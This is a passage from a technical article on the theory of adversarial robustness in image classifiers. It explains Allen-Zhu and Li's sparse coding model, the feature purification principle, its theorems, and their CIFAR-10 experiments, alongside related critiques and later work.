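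Goh computed both terms for the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. The directions that correspond to fine pixel patterns were fragile and predicted the label poorly, and no single direction was both clearly useful and clearly fragile. Goh found two ways to build such a feature by combining directions. An "ensemble" adds up many fragile directions that each predict the label slightly, as the average of the weak coordinates does in the toy model. A "contaminated" feature mixes one robust, useful direction with one that is fragile and useless.

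For example, suppose a robust feature has usefulness 0.9 and an attack can change it by 0.1. A useless feature has usefulness 0, and an attack can change it by 5. If the two are uncorrelated and the attacker can shift both fully at once, their sum, rescaled to variance one, has usefulness 0.64 on clean data and about −3.0 under attack. The definition classifies this sum as a useful non-robust feature, even though its predictive power comes entirely from the robust feature.

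Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this, but argued that contaminated features cannot explain the fixed-label result. An attack on such a feature would change mainly its useless part. The predictive part would still be paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on the resulting images would fail on real ones. Ilyas and colleagues make this point in a remark in the published paper, saying that their experiments support a stronger statement than their definitions can express. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) later suggested a subtler kind of mixing, in which small predictive patterns that look meaningless on their own are entangled with the patterns behind robust features.

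Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous. A feature can be any function, so for every robust feature there is another that agrees with it on all real data but takes very different values at nearby points. Every dataset therefore has useful, non-robust features under this definition. Whether a dataset has them in a more meaningful sense must depend on which functions a network can represent and which of those it learns in training. Allen-Zhu and Li took up this question in 2020 by studying what a network's hidden neurons learn in clean training and how adversarial training changes them.

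## Allen-Zhu and Li's 2020 data model, and why linear classifiers fail on it

Ilyas and colleagues took a network's features as given and asked which of them an attacker can reverse. Allen-Zhu and Li, who define a feature as the weight vector of a hidden neuron, asked where features come from, why the features from clean training leave an accurate network fragile, and how adversarial training repairs them.

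Li presented the work on 16 March 2020, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *2019-2020 Seminars*, and the paper appeared online that May. It was accepted at FOCS 2021, which met in February 2022, and a fourth version followed in June 2022. The abstract of the March talk already contains the main claim, that clean and adversarial training both move the neurons to features that have almost no correlation with their random starting weights, and that clean training alone finds a large part of what adversarial training ends up with.

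A proof of this kind requires an exact description of the data. Allen-Zhu and Li chose a distribution on which a classifier can be both accurate and robust, so if a network trained on this data is fragile, the cause must lie in the network or its training. The toy model of Tsipras and colleagues would not support this conclusion, because it builds in a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

### Inputs as sums of a few dictionary vectors

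The distribution is a sparse coding model, which people have long used to describe images and text. It treats each input as a sum of a few vectors from a fixed dictionary, plus noise. For a photograph, the dictionary might contain edges and small patches of texture, of which any one picture uses only a few. In symbols,

x = Mz + noise

where M is a d × d matrix whose columns M₁ to M_d are the dictionary vectors, and z is a hidden list of d coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The learner sees x and its label but never M or z.

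Allen-Zhu and Li take M to be orthogonal, meaning that the dictionary vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. The dot product ⟨Mᵢ, x⟩ then equals zᵢ plus a little noise, so anyone who knows the dictionary can read off each coefficient separately. M also preserves lengths, so a perturbation of l2 length 0.01 in x changes the coefficients by a vector of length 0.01. This choice simplifies the problem by ruling out fragility caused by dictionary vectors that overlap and are hard to tell apart.

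The assumptions about z are as follows.

- The coefficients are independent of each other. Knowing that one pattern is present gives no information about the rest.
- Each coefficient is symmetric around zero, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. The presence of a pattern therefore says nothing about the label, and only its sign matters.
- A coefficient is either exactly zero or has a size between 1/√k and 1. This leaves a gap between "absent" and "present", which a robust classifier can exploit.
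- A given coefficient is active (not zero) with a small size of order 1/√k in about k out of every d inputs. About k coefficients are therefore active in each input, and k must be smaller than d^0.499, which is just under √d.
- With a probability of order 1/d, a coefficient reaches the maximum size of 1. An input has a few of these large coefficients at most, and often none.
- The average of zᵢ² is of order 1/d, so the d coefficients together give the input a length of about 1.

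The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients,

y = sign( w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d )

with all weights of roughly the same size. Unlike the coordinates in the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, no dictionary vector is more informative than another, and none is more fragile.

Allen-Zhu and Li allow Gaussian noise spread over all directions, whose total length can be several times the signal's. They also allow spikes along single dictionary vectors, as long as they are of smaller order than 1/√k, too small to be mistaken for active coefficients. Their negative results hold even without noise.

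### A linear classifier and a thresholded one

The weighted sum that defines the label is a linear function of x when there is no noise, because zᵢ = ⟨Mᵢ, x⟩. The obvious classifier is therefore linear:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · ⟨Mᵢ, x⟩

The linear classifier is right on every noise-free input. To see how fragile it is, let d = 1,000,000 and k = 256, and let every weight be +1 or −1. For simplicity, suppose exactly 256 coefficients are active, each of size 1/√256 = 0.0625, and ignore the rare large ones. The input then has length √256 × 0.0625 = 1. The score f(x) sums 256 terms of ±0.0625 with random signs, so its absolute value is typically about √256 × 0.0625 = 1 too.

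Suppose the score is +1. The attacker lowers every wᵢ · ⟨Mᵢ, x⟩ by 0.000001, including the 999,744 that are zero. Each change is 62,500 times smaller than an active coefficient, but the million changes together lower the score to zero. The l2 length of the perturbation is √1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001, a thousandth of the input's length, and a slightly larger perturbation in the same direction flips the label.

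Nearly all of that damage comes from coefficients that are inactive in this input. The classifier cannot give them zero weight, since each is active in some other input and helps determine its label. Each dictionary vector is useful for classifying about one input in 3,900, but an attacker can perturb any input along it.

A classifier could avoid this by ignoring coefficients that are too small to be real. Allen-Zhu and Li consider the function

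g(x) = Σ wᵢ · ⟨Mᵢ, x⟩ · 1[ |⟨Mᵢ, x⟩| ≥ 1/(2√k) ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With k = 256 the threshold is 0.031, half the size of an active coefficient. Now let the attacker use a perturbation of length 0.03, thirty times longer than before. No single coefficient can change by more than 0.03. The inactive ones therefore stay below the threshold and contribute nothing, and the active ones stay above it, at 0.0325 or more. The attacker can only shift the active coefficients, and the best way is to spread the perturbation evenly over all 256, which changes the score by √256 × 0.03 = 0.48. An input with a score of 1 keeps its sign.

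An attacker can still flip inputs with scores below 0.48, and there are quite a few of them. If the score is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, an attacker can flip the following shares of inputs:

| Perturbation length | Linear classifier f | Thresholded function g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 68% | 1% |
| 0.003 | 99.7% | 4% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 13% |
| 0.03 | nearly 100% | 37% |

The numbers only illustrate the theorems, which describe what happens as d grows without limit and do not specify constant factors. Perturbations with a length of order 1/√d are enough to flip the linear classifier's prediction on most inputs, while the thresholded function withstands any perturbation whose length is of smaller order than 1/√k. Since k is below √d, the ratio of the second length to the first grows with d.

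The thresholded function is also less affected by ordinary noise. Suppose each coefficient receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, making the noise as long as the signal. In the linear score, a million of these errors add up to one with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the score itself, and clean accuracy falls to about 75%. The thresholded score includes only the errors on the 256 active coefficients. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.016, and accuracy stays above 99%.

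On noise-free inputs, f and g give the same score, because every coefficient is either zero or above the threshold. They differ only on inputs that never occur in the data. This is a case of Nakkiran's objection that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart. By the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, f is a useful non-robust feature and g is a robust one, yet both depend on the same patterns in the data. Whether a classifier is fragile here therefore depends on which of the two functions it has learned.

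A two-layer ReLU network can come close to g with two neurons for each dictionary vector:

Σ wᵢ · [ ReLU(⟨Mᵢ, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨Mᵢ, x⟩ − b) ]

One neuron responds when the coefficient is above b and the other when it is below −b, and both output zero in between. The pair passes on only the part of the coefficient beyond b, so with b = 0.031 the scores in the example are half as large, and so are the perturbations that the network can withstand. Otherwise it works the same way. The bias b acts as the threshold only if the neuron's weight vector lies almost exactly along a single dictionary vector, so a robust network of this kind has to find the dictionary, which is not given.

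### Models that cannot be robust however they are trained

The weights of f were those of the labelling rule, and it might seem that better-chosen weights would make a linear classifier robust. They cannot, and the reason is short. Let the classifier be the sign of ⟨u, x⟩ for any vector u. Each coefficient has an average square of about 1/d and the coefficients are independent, so the score has a standard deviation of about ‖u‖/√d. A perturbation of length ε along u changes the score by ε · ‖u‖. The ratio of the two is

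ε · ‖u‖ ÷ ( ‖u‖/√d ) = ε · √d

and u has dropped out. With ε = 3/√d, which is 0.003 in the example, the attacker can move the score by three standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least eight ninths of all inputs lie within that distance of zero, so the attacker can flip them all. Adding a constant to the score does not help either. A small constant only makes the attacker use a somewhat longer perturbation, and a large one makes the classifier give the same answer to nearly every input. Adversarial training cannot find a robust linear classifier on this data because there isn't one.

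Allen-Zhu and Li prove a lower bound on robust error that also covers much richer models, such as polynomials of any constant degree and the neural tangent kernel. It holds for l-infinity attacks on noise-free data, with the dictionary vectors equal to the coordinate axes (M = I), so that each coefficient is one coordinate of the input. Whatever the training method or the amount of data, the robust error is at least about one half, which is no better than random guessing. The thresholded function g survives l-infinity attacks up to a radius of order 1/k, because such an attack can change k active coordinates by at most k times the radius in total. The bound applies at radii smaller than that, where g is still robust.

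Polynomial classifiers suppress small changes better than linear ones, but they still fail when an attacker can change enough coordinates at once. In the cubic classifier Σ wᵢ · xᵢ³, cubing shrinks small numbers far more than large ones, so it acts as a soft threshold. An active coordinate of 0.0625 contributes 0.00024, while a change of 0.001 to an inactive one contributes only a billionth. But an l-infinity attacker may change every coordinate. If each inactive coordinate moves by 1/k², the total effect is about d/k⁶, compared with a typical score of about 1/k, so the attacker wins once d is larger than k⁵. With a higher-degree polynomial, d has to be a higher power of k for the attack to succeed. Some power is high enough for any fixed degree, which is why the theorem takes k to be a small power of d. In the worked example, k is about d^0.4, which is too large for this argument to apply.

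The choice of norm matters, because an attacker who spreads an l2 budget of ε over all d coordinates changes the cubic score by only ε³/√d, which is negligible. The cubic is still a poor classifier, because one of the rare coefficients of size 1 would outweigh all the others, but it is not fragile in the way a linear classifier is. The gap between 1/√d and 1/√k in the previous section is therefore specific to linear classifiers, and the wider bound to l-infinity attacks on very sparse data.

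### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel is a simplified account of how very wide networks train. With enough neurons, each weight vector needs to move only slightly for the network as a whole to fit the data. One can then replace the network by its straight-line approximation around the random starting weights. For a two-layer ReLU network whose neurons start at w₁ to wₘ, with biases b₁ to bₘ, the part that training can change is

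p(x) = Σ ⟨vⱼ, x⟩ · 1[ ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ ≥ bⱼ ]

Here vⱼ is the small change to neuron j, with the neuron's output weight absorbed into it. The condition in brackets uses only the starting weights to determine whether the neuron is on. Since p is linear in the vⱼ, training them amounts to fitting a linear model on a large set of fixed random features. This is a kernel method because the result depends on the inputs only through the similarity between pairs of them, measured as their dot product times the share of neurons that are on for both. Researchers also call this regime lazy training.

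The simplification made it possible to prove that gradient descent finds a good solution, and much of deep learning theory relied on it for some years. But the neurons' features hardly change in this regime, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li say that in real training the features end up nearly uncorrelated with their initial values.

The example gives some intuition for why the kernel cannot be robust on this data. To act as a threshold on one coefficient, a neuron must switch on and off according to that coefficient alone. But a random weight vector of length 1 in a million dimensions has a component of about 0.001 along any given dictionary vector. An active coefficient therefore changes ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ by about 0.00006, which is a sixteenth of the inner product's typical size of 0.001. The other 255 active coefficients determine most of the rest, so every neuron responds to a random mixture of the whole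 dictionary. The theorem shows that no choice of the vⱼ makes the kernel robust, as long as the number of neurons is at most some fixed power of d.

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. They prove that wide networks in the lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their starting values, are vulnerable to a single step of gradient ascent on the input, even when the networks are guaranteed to generalise well. This extends earlier proofs that one gradient step finds adversarial examples for networks with purely random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's result covers only one distribution, but on that distribution it rules out every function the kernel can express, including any that adversarial training might pick.

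### Complexity and robustness

In a plain-language account of the paper, Microsoft Research describes two views of model complexity. One is that complexity hurts robustness, because large networks fit the data in an overcomplicated way that leaves a harmful perturbation near every input. The other is that complexity helps, because only complex, nonlinear models can be robust.

The second idea already had some theoretical support. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) constructs classification tasks on which a simple classifier is highly accurate, even under random noise, but every simple classifier fails under adversarial attack. More complex classifiers succeed, though in some tasks they must be exponentially more complex. There is also a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy among the simple classifiers. Another explanation for the trade-off that Tsipras and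 colleagues observed could therefore be that it comes from the kind of classifier people use and would disappear with a better one.

Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound supports this reading for their data model. It also adds a natural distribution and a model class that theorists had taken seriously as a description of real networks. The bound may help explain why adversarial training failed on Mądry and colleagues' small networks, which ended up giving every input the same label. If a class of models contains no robust classifier, adversarial training may be unable to do better than a constant answer.

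"Complexity" is a slightly misleading word for what the neural tangent kernel lacks, which is the ability to turn its neurons towards single dictionary vectors. It fails even when it has far more neurons than the robust ReLU network, which needs only two per dictionary vector.

A two-layer ReLU network can represent a robust classifier for this data, but Allen-Zhu and Li prove that clean training does not find it. Clean training fails because every neuron also picks up a dense mixture, a small component made of tiny amounts of nearly all the dictionary vectors. Reaching the robust solution therefore requires both a network that can learn its own features and adversarial training.

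How much of this applies to photographs is uncertain, because the theorems require d to be very large, and d may not be large enough in real datasets for the gap to matter. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, and the assumption on k limits k to about 55. The radii 1/√d and 1/√k are then about 0.018 and 0.135. They differ by a factor of about seven, and the unspecified constants in the theorems could easily be that large.

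The data model is also much simpler than real images. Patterns in images occur together, so their coefficients are not independent. A useful dictionary for images may need more vectors than there are pixels, and those vectors could not all be at right angles to each other. A label such as "dog" also depends on how patterns are arranged, which a weighted sum of coefficients does not capture. According to Microsoft Research, the researchers regard the finding as very provisional and expect that the fragile part of a neuron trained on natural images may have structure beyond being dense. They would also like to extend the mathematics to deeper networks, where purification might happen layer by layer.

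## What adversarial training provably removes

After clean training, each neuron in Allen-Zhu and Li's network has a large component along a dictionary vector and a small dense mixture of other patterns. The mixture builds up because gradient descent adds a little of every pattern that agrees with the label. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training makes this network robust while hardly changing its weights, and they propose that something similar happens in real networks.

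### The feature purification principle

According to Allen-Zhu and Li's principle of feature purification, adversarial training mostly cleans a small part of each feature that clean training has already learned. It neither learns new robust features nor discards the existing non-robust ones.

The exact version compares three sets of weights for each neuron: the random starting weights w⁰, the weights w after clean training, and the weights w′ after adversarial training that starts from w. Allen-Zhu and Li measure the similarity of two weight vectors by the absolute cosine of the angle between them,

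θ(u, v) = |⟨u, v⟩| / ( ‖u‖ · ‖v‖ ),

which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The principle holds if a network meets three conditions:

- For most neurons, θ(w⁰, w) and θ(w⁰, w′) are at most c, a small constant such as 0.2.
- For most neurons, θ(w, w′) is at least C, a large constant such as 0.8.
- For most pairs of different neurons, the similarity of their weights is at most c.

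The first condition excludes lazy training. The second means that most of what the network has learned after adversarial training was already there after clean training. The third excludes networks that meet the second trivially because all their neurons point the same way. In the two-layer theorem, c tends to 0 and C tends to 1 as the dimension d grows.

This seems to contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that adversarial training makes networks rely less on non-robust features. In the sparse coding model, much of the disagreement is about the word "feature". The mixture in each neuron points roughly along the weighted sum of all dictionary vectors. That sum is the fragile linear classifier described earlier, and it is a useful non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definitions. Adversarial training removes a small copy of it from every neuron, and whether that discards a feature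 or cleans one depends on the definition. Later work proves that adversarial training does suppress non-robust patterns when the data has separate robust and non-robust ones.

### Why perturbed inputs shrink the mixture

The earlier example had a million dictionary vectors, 256 active coefficients of size 0.0625, and a network with two ReLU neurons per dictionary vector. The two neurons share a weight vector and have a threshold of 0.031. For simplicity, we assume that every dictionary vector counts towards the label with weight +1.

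On an input x with label y, gradient descent moves the weights of every active neuron in the direction y·x. Averaged over inputs with equal weight, this adds 0.0031 times the neuron's own dictionary vector and 0.0000008 times each of the others. The second coefficient is 0.000256, or k/d, times the first. So suppose that after clean training each neuron contains one unit of its own dictionary vector and 0.000256 of every other. The mixture of other vectors then has length √1,000,000 × 0.000256 = 0.256, about a quarter of the length of the neuron's own part.

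Training on clean inputs doesn't push gradient descent to remove the mixtures, because they slightly help classification. An input whose coefficients add up to 1 gets a score of 0.5 from the main parts of the neurons, and the mixtures add another 0.066 on the correct side.

Adversarial training replaces x by x + δ, so the update becomes y·(x + δ). The fast gradient method (FGM) takes δ along the gradient of the network's output, which is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. The main parts of the 256 active ones point in 256 different directions and add up to a length of only √256 = 16. Their mixtures all point the same way and add up to 256 × 0.256 = 66. The perturbation is therefore almost entirely dense, and because it works against the correct label, y·δ points against the mixture whatever the label is. With a perturbation radius of 0.01, the average update to a neuron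 that is on has these parts:

| Direction | Added by the input | Added by the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own dictionary vector | +0.0031 | −0.00016 |
| Each other dictionary vector | +0.0000008 | −0.0000097 |

The perturbation hardly affects the growth of the main part, but it shrinks the mixture twelve times as strongly as the input grows it. As the mixture shrinks, FGM puts less of the perturbation into dense directions, and the two effects balance when the mixture is about a fiftieth of its original size. At that point, the input still adds 0.0031 to the main part per update, while the perturbation, now concentrated on the active coefficients, subtracts only about 0.0006.

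An attacker who lowers every coefficient by 0.00001 uses a perturbation of length 0.01. With the mixture in place, this lowers the dot product in each neuron by 1,000,000 × 0.000256 × 0.00001 = 0.00256. Over the 256 active pairs, the total is about 0.66, enough to flip the classification of an input with a score of 0.57. Without the mixture, each dot product falls by only 0.00001, through the neuron's own dictionary vector. The total is then about 0.003, which lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.497.

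| Network | Inputs flipped by the dense perturbation | Inputs flipped by the best perturbation of length 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| With the mixture | 76% | 77% |
| Without the mixture | 0.4% | 25% |

The remaining 25% are inputs with scores near zero. This share tends to zero in the theorem, where the radius shrinks relative to 1/√k. In the example, the radius is about a sixth of 1/√k.

### Theorem 5.3

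The theorem applies to a two-layer ReLU network that has finished clean training and is then adversarially trained, using any attack that stays within an l2 radius somewhat below 1/√k. Its three parts each hold with high probability for large d.

1. The network's error against the attack used in training tends to zero.
2. If that attack is FGM, the error against every perturbation within the radius also tends to zero.
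3. The total change in the weights during adversarial training is a vanishing fraction of their total size.

The second part is the most surprising because it guarantees robustness to attacks that were not used in training. Another theorem shows that clean training leaves the same network fragile at a radius in this range. Together, the two results show that the difference between a fragile and a robust network is a small change to the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li believed they were the first to prove that a ReLU network can be fragile after clean training and robust after adversarial training.

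Theorem 5.4 extends the result to l-infinity attacks, for dictionaries in which each vector is concentrated on a few coordinates. A network trained on clean data is not robust at a radius slightly above 1/k², while an adversarially trained network is robust up to a radius slightly below 1/k^1.75. The first radius is consistent with the example. If an attacker lowers a million coefficients by τ each, a mixture of k/d per direction lowers every neuron's dot product by k·τ, and the k active neurons together lower the score by k²·τ, which equals 1 when τ is 1/k².

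For k = 256, the two radii are about 0.000015 and 0.00006, which differ only by a factor of four, and the theorem is stated only up to constant factors. The thresholded function from the previous section withstands l-infinity attacks up to a radius of order 1/k, or about 0.004 here, so the trained network may well be robust at larger radii than the proof covers.

### From one gradient step to every perturbation

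The straight-line approximation behind FGM is exact for a ReLU network if no neuron switches on or off within the allowed region.

In the example, no neuron crosses its threshold, because a perturbation of length 0.01 is too short. The output therefore changes linearly with the perturbation, and the best attack is a single step along the gradient, which is what FGM takes. In the general case, noise brings some neurons closer to their thresholds, so the proof has to bound how far the output can deviate from linear. The deviation is small enough that a network with low error against FGM also has low error against every other perturbation of the same length.

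The argument relies on the gap between absent and present coefficients, and on adversarial training changing the neurons' weights only slightly. Larger changes might create new switching points near the data and break the linearity there.

In deep networks, the failure that Mądry and colleagues saw after training on one-step examples can set in suddenly, which later researchers called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) follows a PreAct-ResNet18, a standard image network, as it trains on CIFAR-10 against the l-infinity version of FGM at radius 8/255. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, the network's accuracy against the one-step attack jumps on both training and test images, while its accuracy against ten-step PGD collapses. It has overfitted to the attack rather than to the images. The same thing happens with a different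 one-step attack, so the gradient-sign step is not the only cause.

When one-step adversarial training collapses, the loss appears to stop being close to linear around an image. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) measures how closely the loss gradient at an image agrees with the gradient at a random nearby point, where 1 means they point the same way. This agreement falls sharply at that point in training. A one-step attack then follows a gradient that is wrong a short distance away, so the attack stops working and the network scores well against it.

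Depth cannot be the only cause, because the same work reproduces the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer. One filter (a small weight vector applied at every position in the image) caused most of that collapse, and setting it to zero raised the agreement from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. So the guarantee for FGM does not extend to shallow networks in general either. It depends on the data being sparse, on the thresholds, and on the weights moving only a little, and a single neuron whose weights move far enough could break it.

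Why a network collapses in this way is still unsettled. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) points to fragile patterns in the data that predict the label. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network first learns features shared between classes, then almost completely loses them during the collapse. If that is right, one-step adversarial training can destroy features in a deep network, and the purification principle does not describe such runs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, still find no systematic explanation in earlier work. They liken the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that controls a network's answer. One of their remedies is to restrain unusually large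 weights, which fits the case of the single bad filter.

PGD avoids much of the problem, but the compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps. For a network trained with PGD, the first part of Theorem 5.3 would also guarantee robustness only to PGD, and the stronger second part would not apply because Allen-Zhu and Li prove it for FGM.

### Gaps between the theorem and the principle

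Adversarial training usually starts from random weights, as in Mądry and colleagues' work. Allen-Zhu and Li start from a clean-trained network. This separates what adversarial training adds from what clean training already did, but it also makes the principle easier to satisfy, because features that exist at the start only have to be preserved. With random initial weights, a neuron has no large main part for the perturbation to leave intact, so the calculation in the table above does not apply. The theorem therefore does not establish that adversarial training from scratch would find the same features.

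The first and third parts hold for any attack, including one that always returns a perturbation of zero. Adversarial training against that attack is just more clean training. The network does well against it and the weights hardly move, so both parts hold, but the mixture remains. Low error against a weak attack therefore does not determine which features the network ends up with. In this model, only a strong attack such as FGM forces the mixture's effect to disappear.

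Even with FGM, the proof does not directly show that the mixture in each neuron shrinks, as the name "purification" suggests. It shows that the part of each neuron outside its main directions stays small throughout training. The network's robustness then implies that the mixtures have lost their effect, since a network whose mixtures still added up would not be robust. But the mixtures could also stop adding up without shrinking. If half of them reversed direction and kept their size, the total mixture of a typical set of 256 active neurons would be about 16 times as long as a single one, instead of 256 times. The dense perturbation would then change the score by about 0.04 instead of 0.66. The gradient calculation makes this unlikely, because FGM pushes every neuron's mixture towards zero, but robustness alone does not rule it out.

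The detailed proof bounds the adversarial loss averaged over training steps. The network must therefore be robust at most steps, though in principle it might not be at the last one.

The sparsity of the data matters more than the exact form of the network. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024), which builds on the same idea, calls sparse coding a key assumption of purification. If every pattern were present in every input, all the neurons would be active at once and only the sum of their weight vectors would affect the output. Moving a pattern from one neuron to another would then change nothing, so clean neurons would have no benefit. Other activation functions would work as well as ReLU if they suppress small inputs.

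The patterns cannot be too sparse either. With too few active patterns, the mixture would still exist, but removing it would make little difference to robustness. In the example, the mixture makes the network about k^1.5/√d, or four, times as sensitive to perturbations as the active main parts do. This ratio grows with d only if k is larger than the cube root of d, and the data model requires k to be below the square root of d. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, k must therefore be between about 15 and 55, ignoring constants.

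*Better Representations* argues that under sparse coding, a network of any depth is robust if its first layer has clean features. A proof that training makes a deep network robust in this way would still have to show that training cleans the first layer.

Allen-Zhu and Li weakened their main claim between versions of the paper. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that adversarial examples "are due to" the accumulation of dense mixtures, but in the later version they call the mixtures one of the causes. The weaker wording fits the proof better, because the proof shows that mixtures are enough to make a network fragile on one kind of data. It does not rule out other causes in photographs, including the fragile predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described.

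## Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10, 2020 to 2022

The theorems cover a two-layer network on artificial data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained several standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 to see whether deeper networks behave similarly on photographs. They compared the networks' accuracy, their neurons and the perturbations that fool them. In 2022 they added an experiment on how much of a network must change during adversarial training.

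### Robust accuracy from two starting points

The basic comparison uses a ResNet-34, which is smaller than the ResNet-50 in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, with an l-infinity radius of 8/255. After clean training, it reached 93.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gave 45.7% robust accuracy from random weights and 46.0% from the clean-trained weights. The last two results differ by about 30 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which is within the range of chance.

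For this ResNet, at least, starting adversarial training from clean-trained weights, as in the theorem, does not reduce robustness. But two equally accurate networks can still use different features. Comparing their neurons directly is difficult because networks that start from different random weights learn their features in a different order, and perhaps learn different ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured robustness with their own gradient attacks, so their figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Researchers now usually report results against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to rank defended networks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analyses 98 RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 at the same radius, published between 2018 and 2024. Their robust accuracy averages 53.4%. The most robust network has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean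 accuracy, which is about the clean accuracy of Allen-Zhu and Li's non-robust ResNet-34. However, it is a much larger network, and its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best clean-trained classifier. At the lower end, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 43.21% robust accuracy for a 2020 network that it uses as a baseline.

By this standard, Allen-Zhu and Li's robust networks were ordinary for 2020, and close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported earlier. Allen-Zhu and Li were studying what adversarial training does, so they did not need a record. But the best network on the leaderboard scores nearly thirty points higher, and their findings about the weights may not hold for networks that much more robust.

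### Pictures of neurons and perturbations

A neuron in the first layer of an image classifier has one weight for each colour of each pixel in a small patch, so its weights can be displayed as a picture. Allen-Zhu and Li did this for AlexNet, an older and simpler classifier. After clean training, the pictures showed recognisable patterns, such as edges and areas of colour, with noise on top. Further adversarial training kept the patterns and reduced the noise.

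A deeper neuron's weights apply to the outputs of the layer below, so they are hard to interpret as an image. Allen-Zhu and Li instead started from noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels along the gradient of the neuron's output to find an image that strongly activates it. The resulting images were noisy for clean-trained networks but contained clearer shapes and textures for adversarially trained ones.

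The deep-layer pictures are weaker evidence than the first-layer ones. The gradient used to make them passes through every layer below the neuron, so noise in a picture could come from any of those layers or from the neuron's own weights. The method also uses the same kind of gradient as an attacker. Tsipras and colleagues had already observed that these gradients look more meaningful in adversarially trained networks, so we would expect clearer pictures whether or not purification is the reason.

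Similarly, perturbations that fool a clean-trained network look like random noise, while those computed against an adversarially trained one have visible structure. Microsoft Research writes that "one can visually verify" this difference. The theory predicts that adversarial training makes perturbations less dense, meaning that they contain fewer dictionary vectors, but a person cannot count those vectors by looking at the pixels. A perturbation made of a few very fine patterns could also look like noise, as could the predictive but invisible features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

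### Comparing weights layer by layer

Under the purification principle, adversarial training should leave most neurons' weights pointing in nearly the same direction as before. In the first layer, comparing each neuron's weights before and after is enough to test this. In deeper layers, adversarial training also changes the layers below, so the same weight may apply to a different signal. A neuron could then respond to something new even though its weights are the same, or respond to the same thing as before because its weights have changed.

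Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this by holding the lower layers fixed. To test a given layer, they went through three stages.

1. Train the whole network adversarially, then freeze all the layers below the one being tested.
2. Give the tested layer and those above it new random weights w⁰, and train them on clean images. This produces weights w.
3. Continue training the same layers adversarially, with the lower layers still frozen. This produces weights w′.

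They then computed the absolute cosine between each neuron's weights at the different stages. In stages 2 and 3, the tested layer receives its input from the same robust lower layers, so the experiment comes fairly close to repeating the two-layer setup inside a deep network.

The weights changed as the feature purification principle predicts. Clean training turned the neurons far from their random starting directions, and adversarial training then kept them close to where clean training had left them. That closeness is not a coincidence, because two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 for a neuron with 2,304 weights (a 3 × 3 filter over 256 channels).

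High similarity still leaves room for a lot of change. If the similarity between w and w′ is 0.8, the value given earlier as an example of a "large" constant, the neuron has turned by 37 degrees, and the part of w′ at right angles to w is three quarters as long as the part along it. By comparison, removing the whole mixture in the worked example with a million dictionary vectors leaves a similarity of about 0.97. A deep network can therefore satisfy the principle while changing much more than the theory requires, and some of that change might be new features.

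Robust accuracy after stage 2 was still 0%, even though the frozen layers came from a robust network. Clean training of the upper layers alone is evidently enough to make the network non-robust again. This fits the idea that mixtures build up at every depth and that adversarial training has to remove them layer by layer. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* argues that clean features in the first layer are enough to make a network of any depth robust, but this result suggests that the argument does not apply to ordinary classifiers on photographs.

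Ilyas and colleagues' account can also explain the 0%. A robust network's lower layers probably still pass on some fragile signals, and upper layers trained on clean data would use any that help predict the label. Several fairly robust signals can also add up to a fragile one, as in Goh's "ensemble" features. The result shows that some of the fragility is in the upper layers, but not what it consists of.

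The main weakness of the test is that Allen-Zhu and Li stopped stage 3 early so that the neurons would not drift. This makes high similarity more likely, since weights usually move less in less time. Stopping early may be justified, because neurons can drift during long training without affecting robustness, and that drift would hide the change that matters. But the principle is partly about how far the neurons would move in a full run. The test therefore supports the claim that adversarial training can begin by making small corrections to existing features. It is much weaker evidence that the features at the end of a normal run are still mostly those of clean training.

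A comparison with extra clean training would help here. If the neurons turned just as far when clean training continued for the same length of time, most of the movement in stage 3 would have little to do with adversarial examples. Later studies by other groups have mostly examined which image features robust networks respond to, rather than how far the weights move.

### Rebuilding perturbations from a few features

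Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how dense the perturbations are with a calculation that does not depend on how they look. If the sparse coding model is roughly right, and the network has learned something close to the dictionary, a few learned features should be enough to rebuild an image. A few should also be enough to rebuild a perturbation against a robust network, but not one against a clean-trained network.

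The Lasso is a standard method for finding such a rebuilding. Given a target x and a matrix W whose columns are the learned features, it looks for coefficients z that minimise

‖x − Wz‖² + λ · ( |z₁| + … + |zₘ| )

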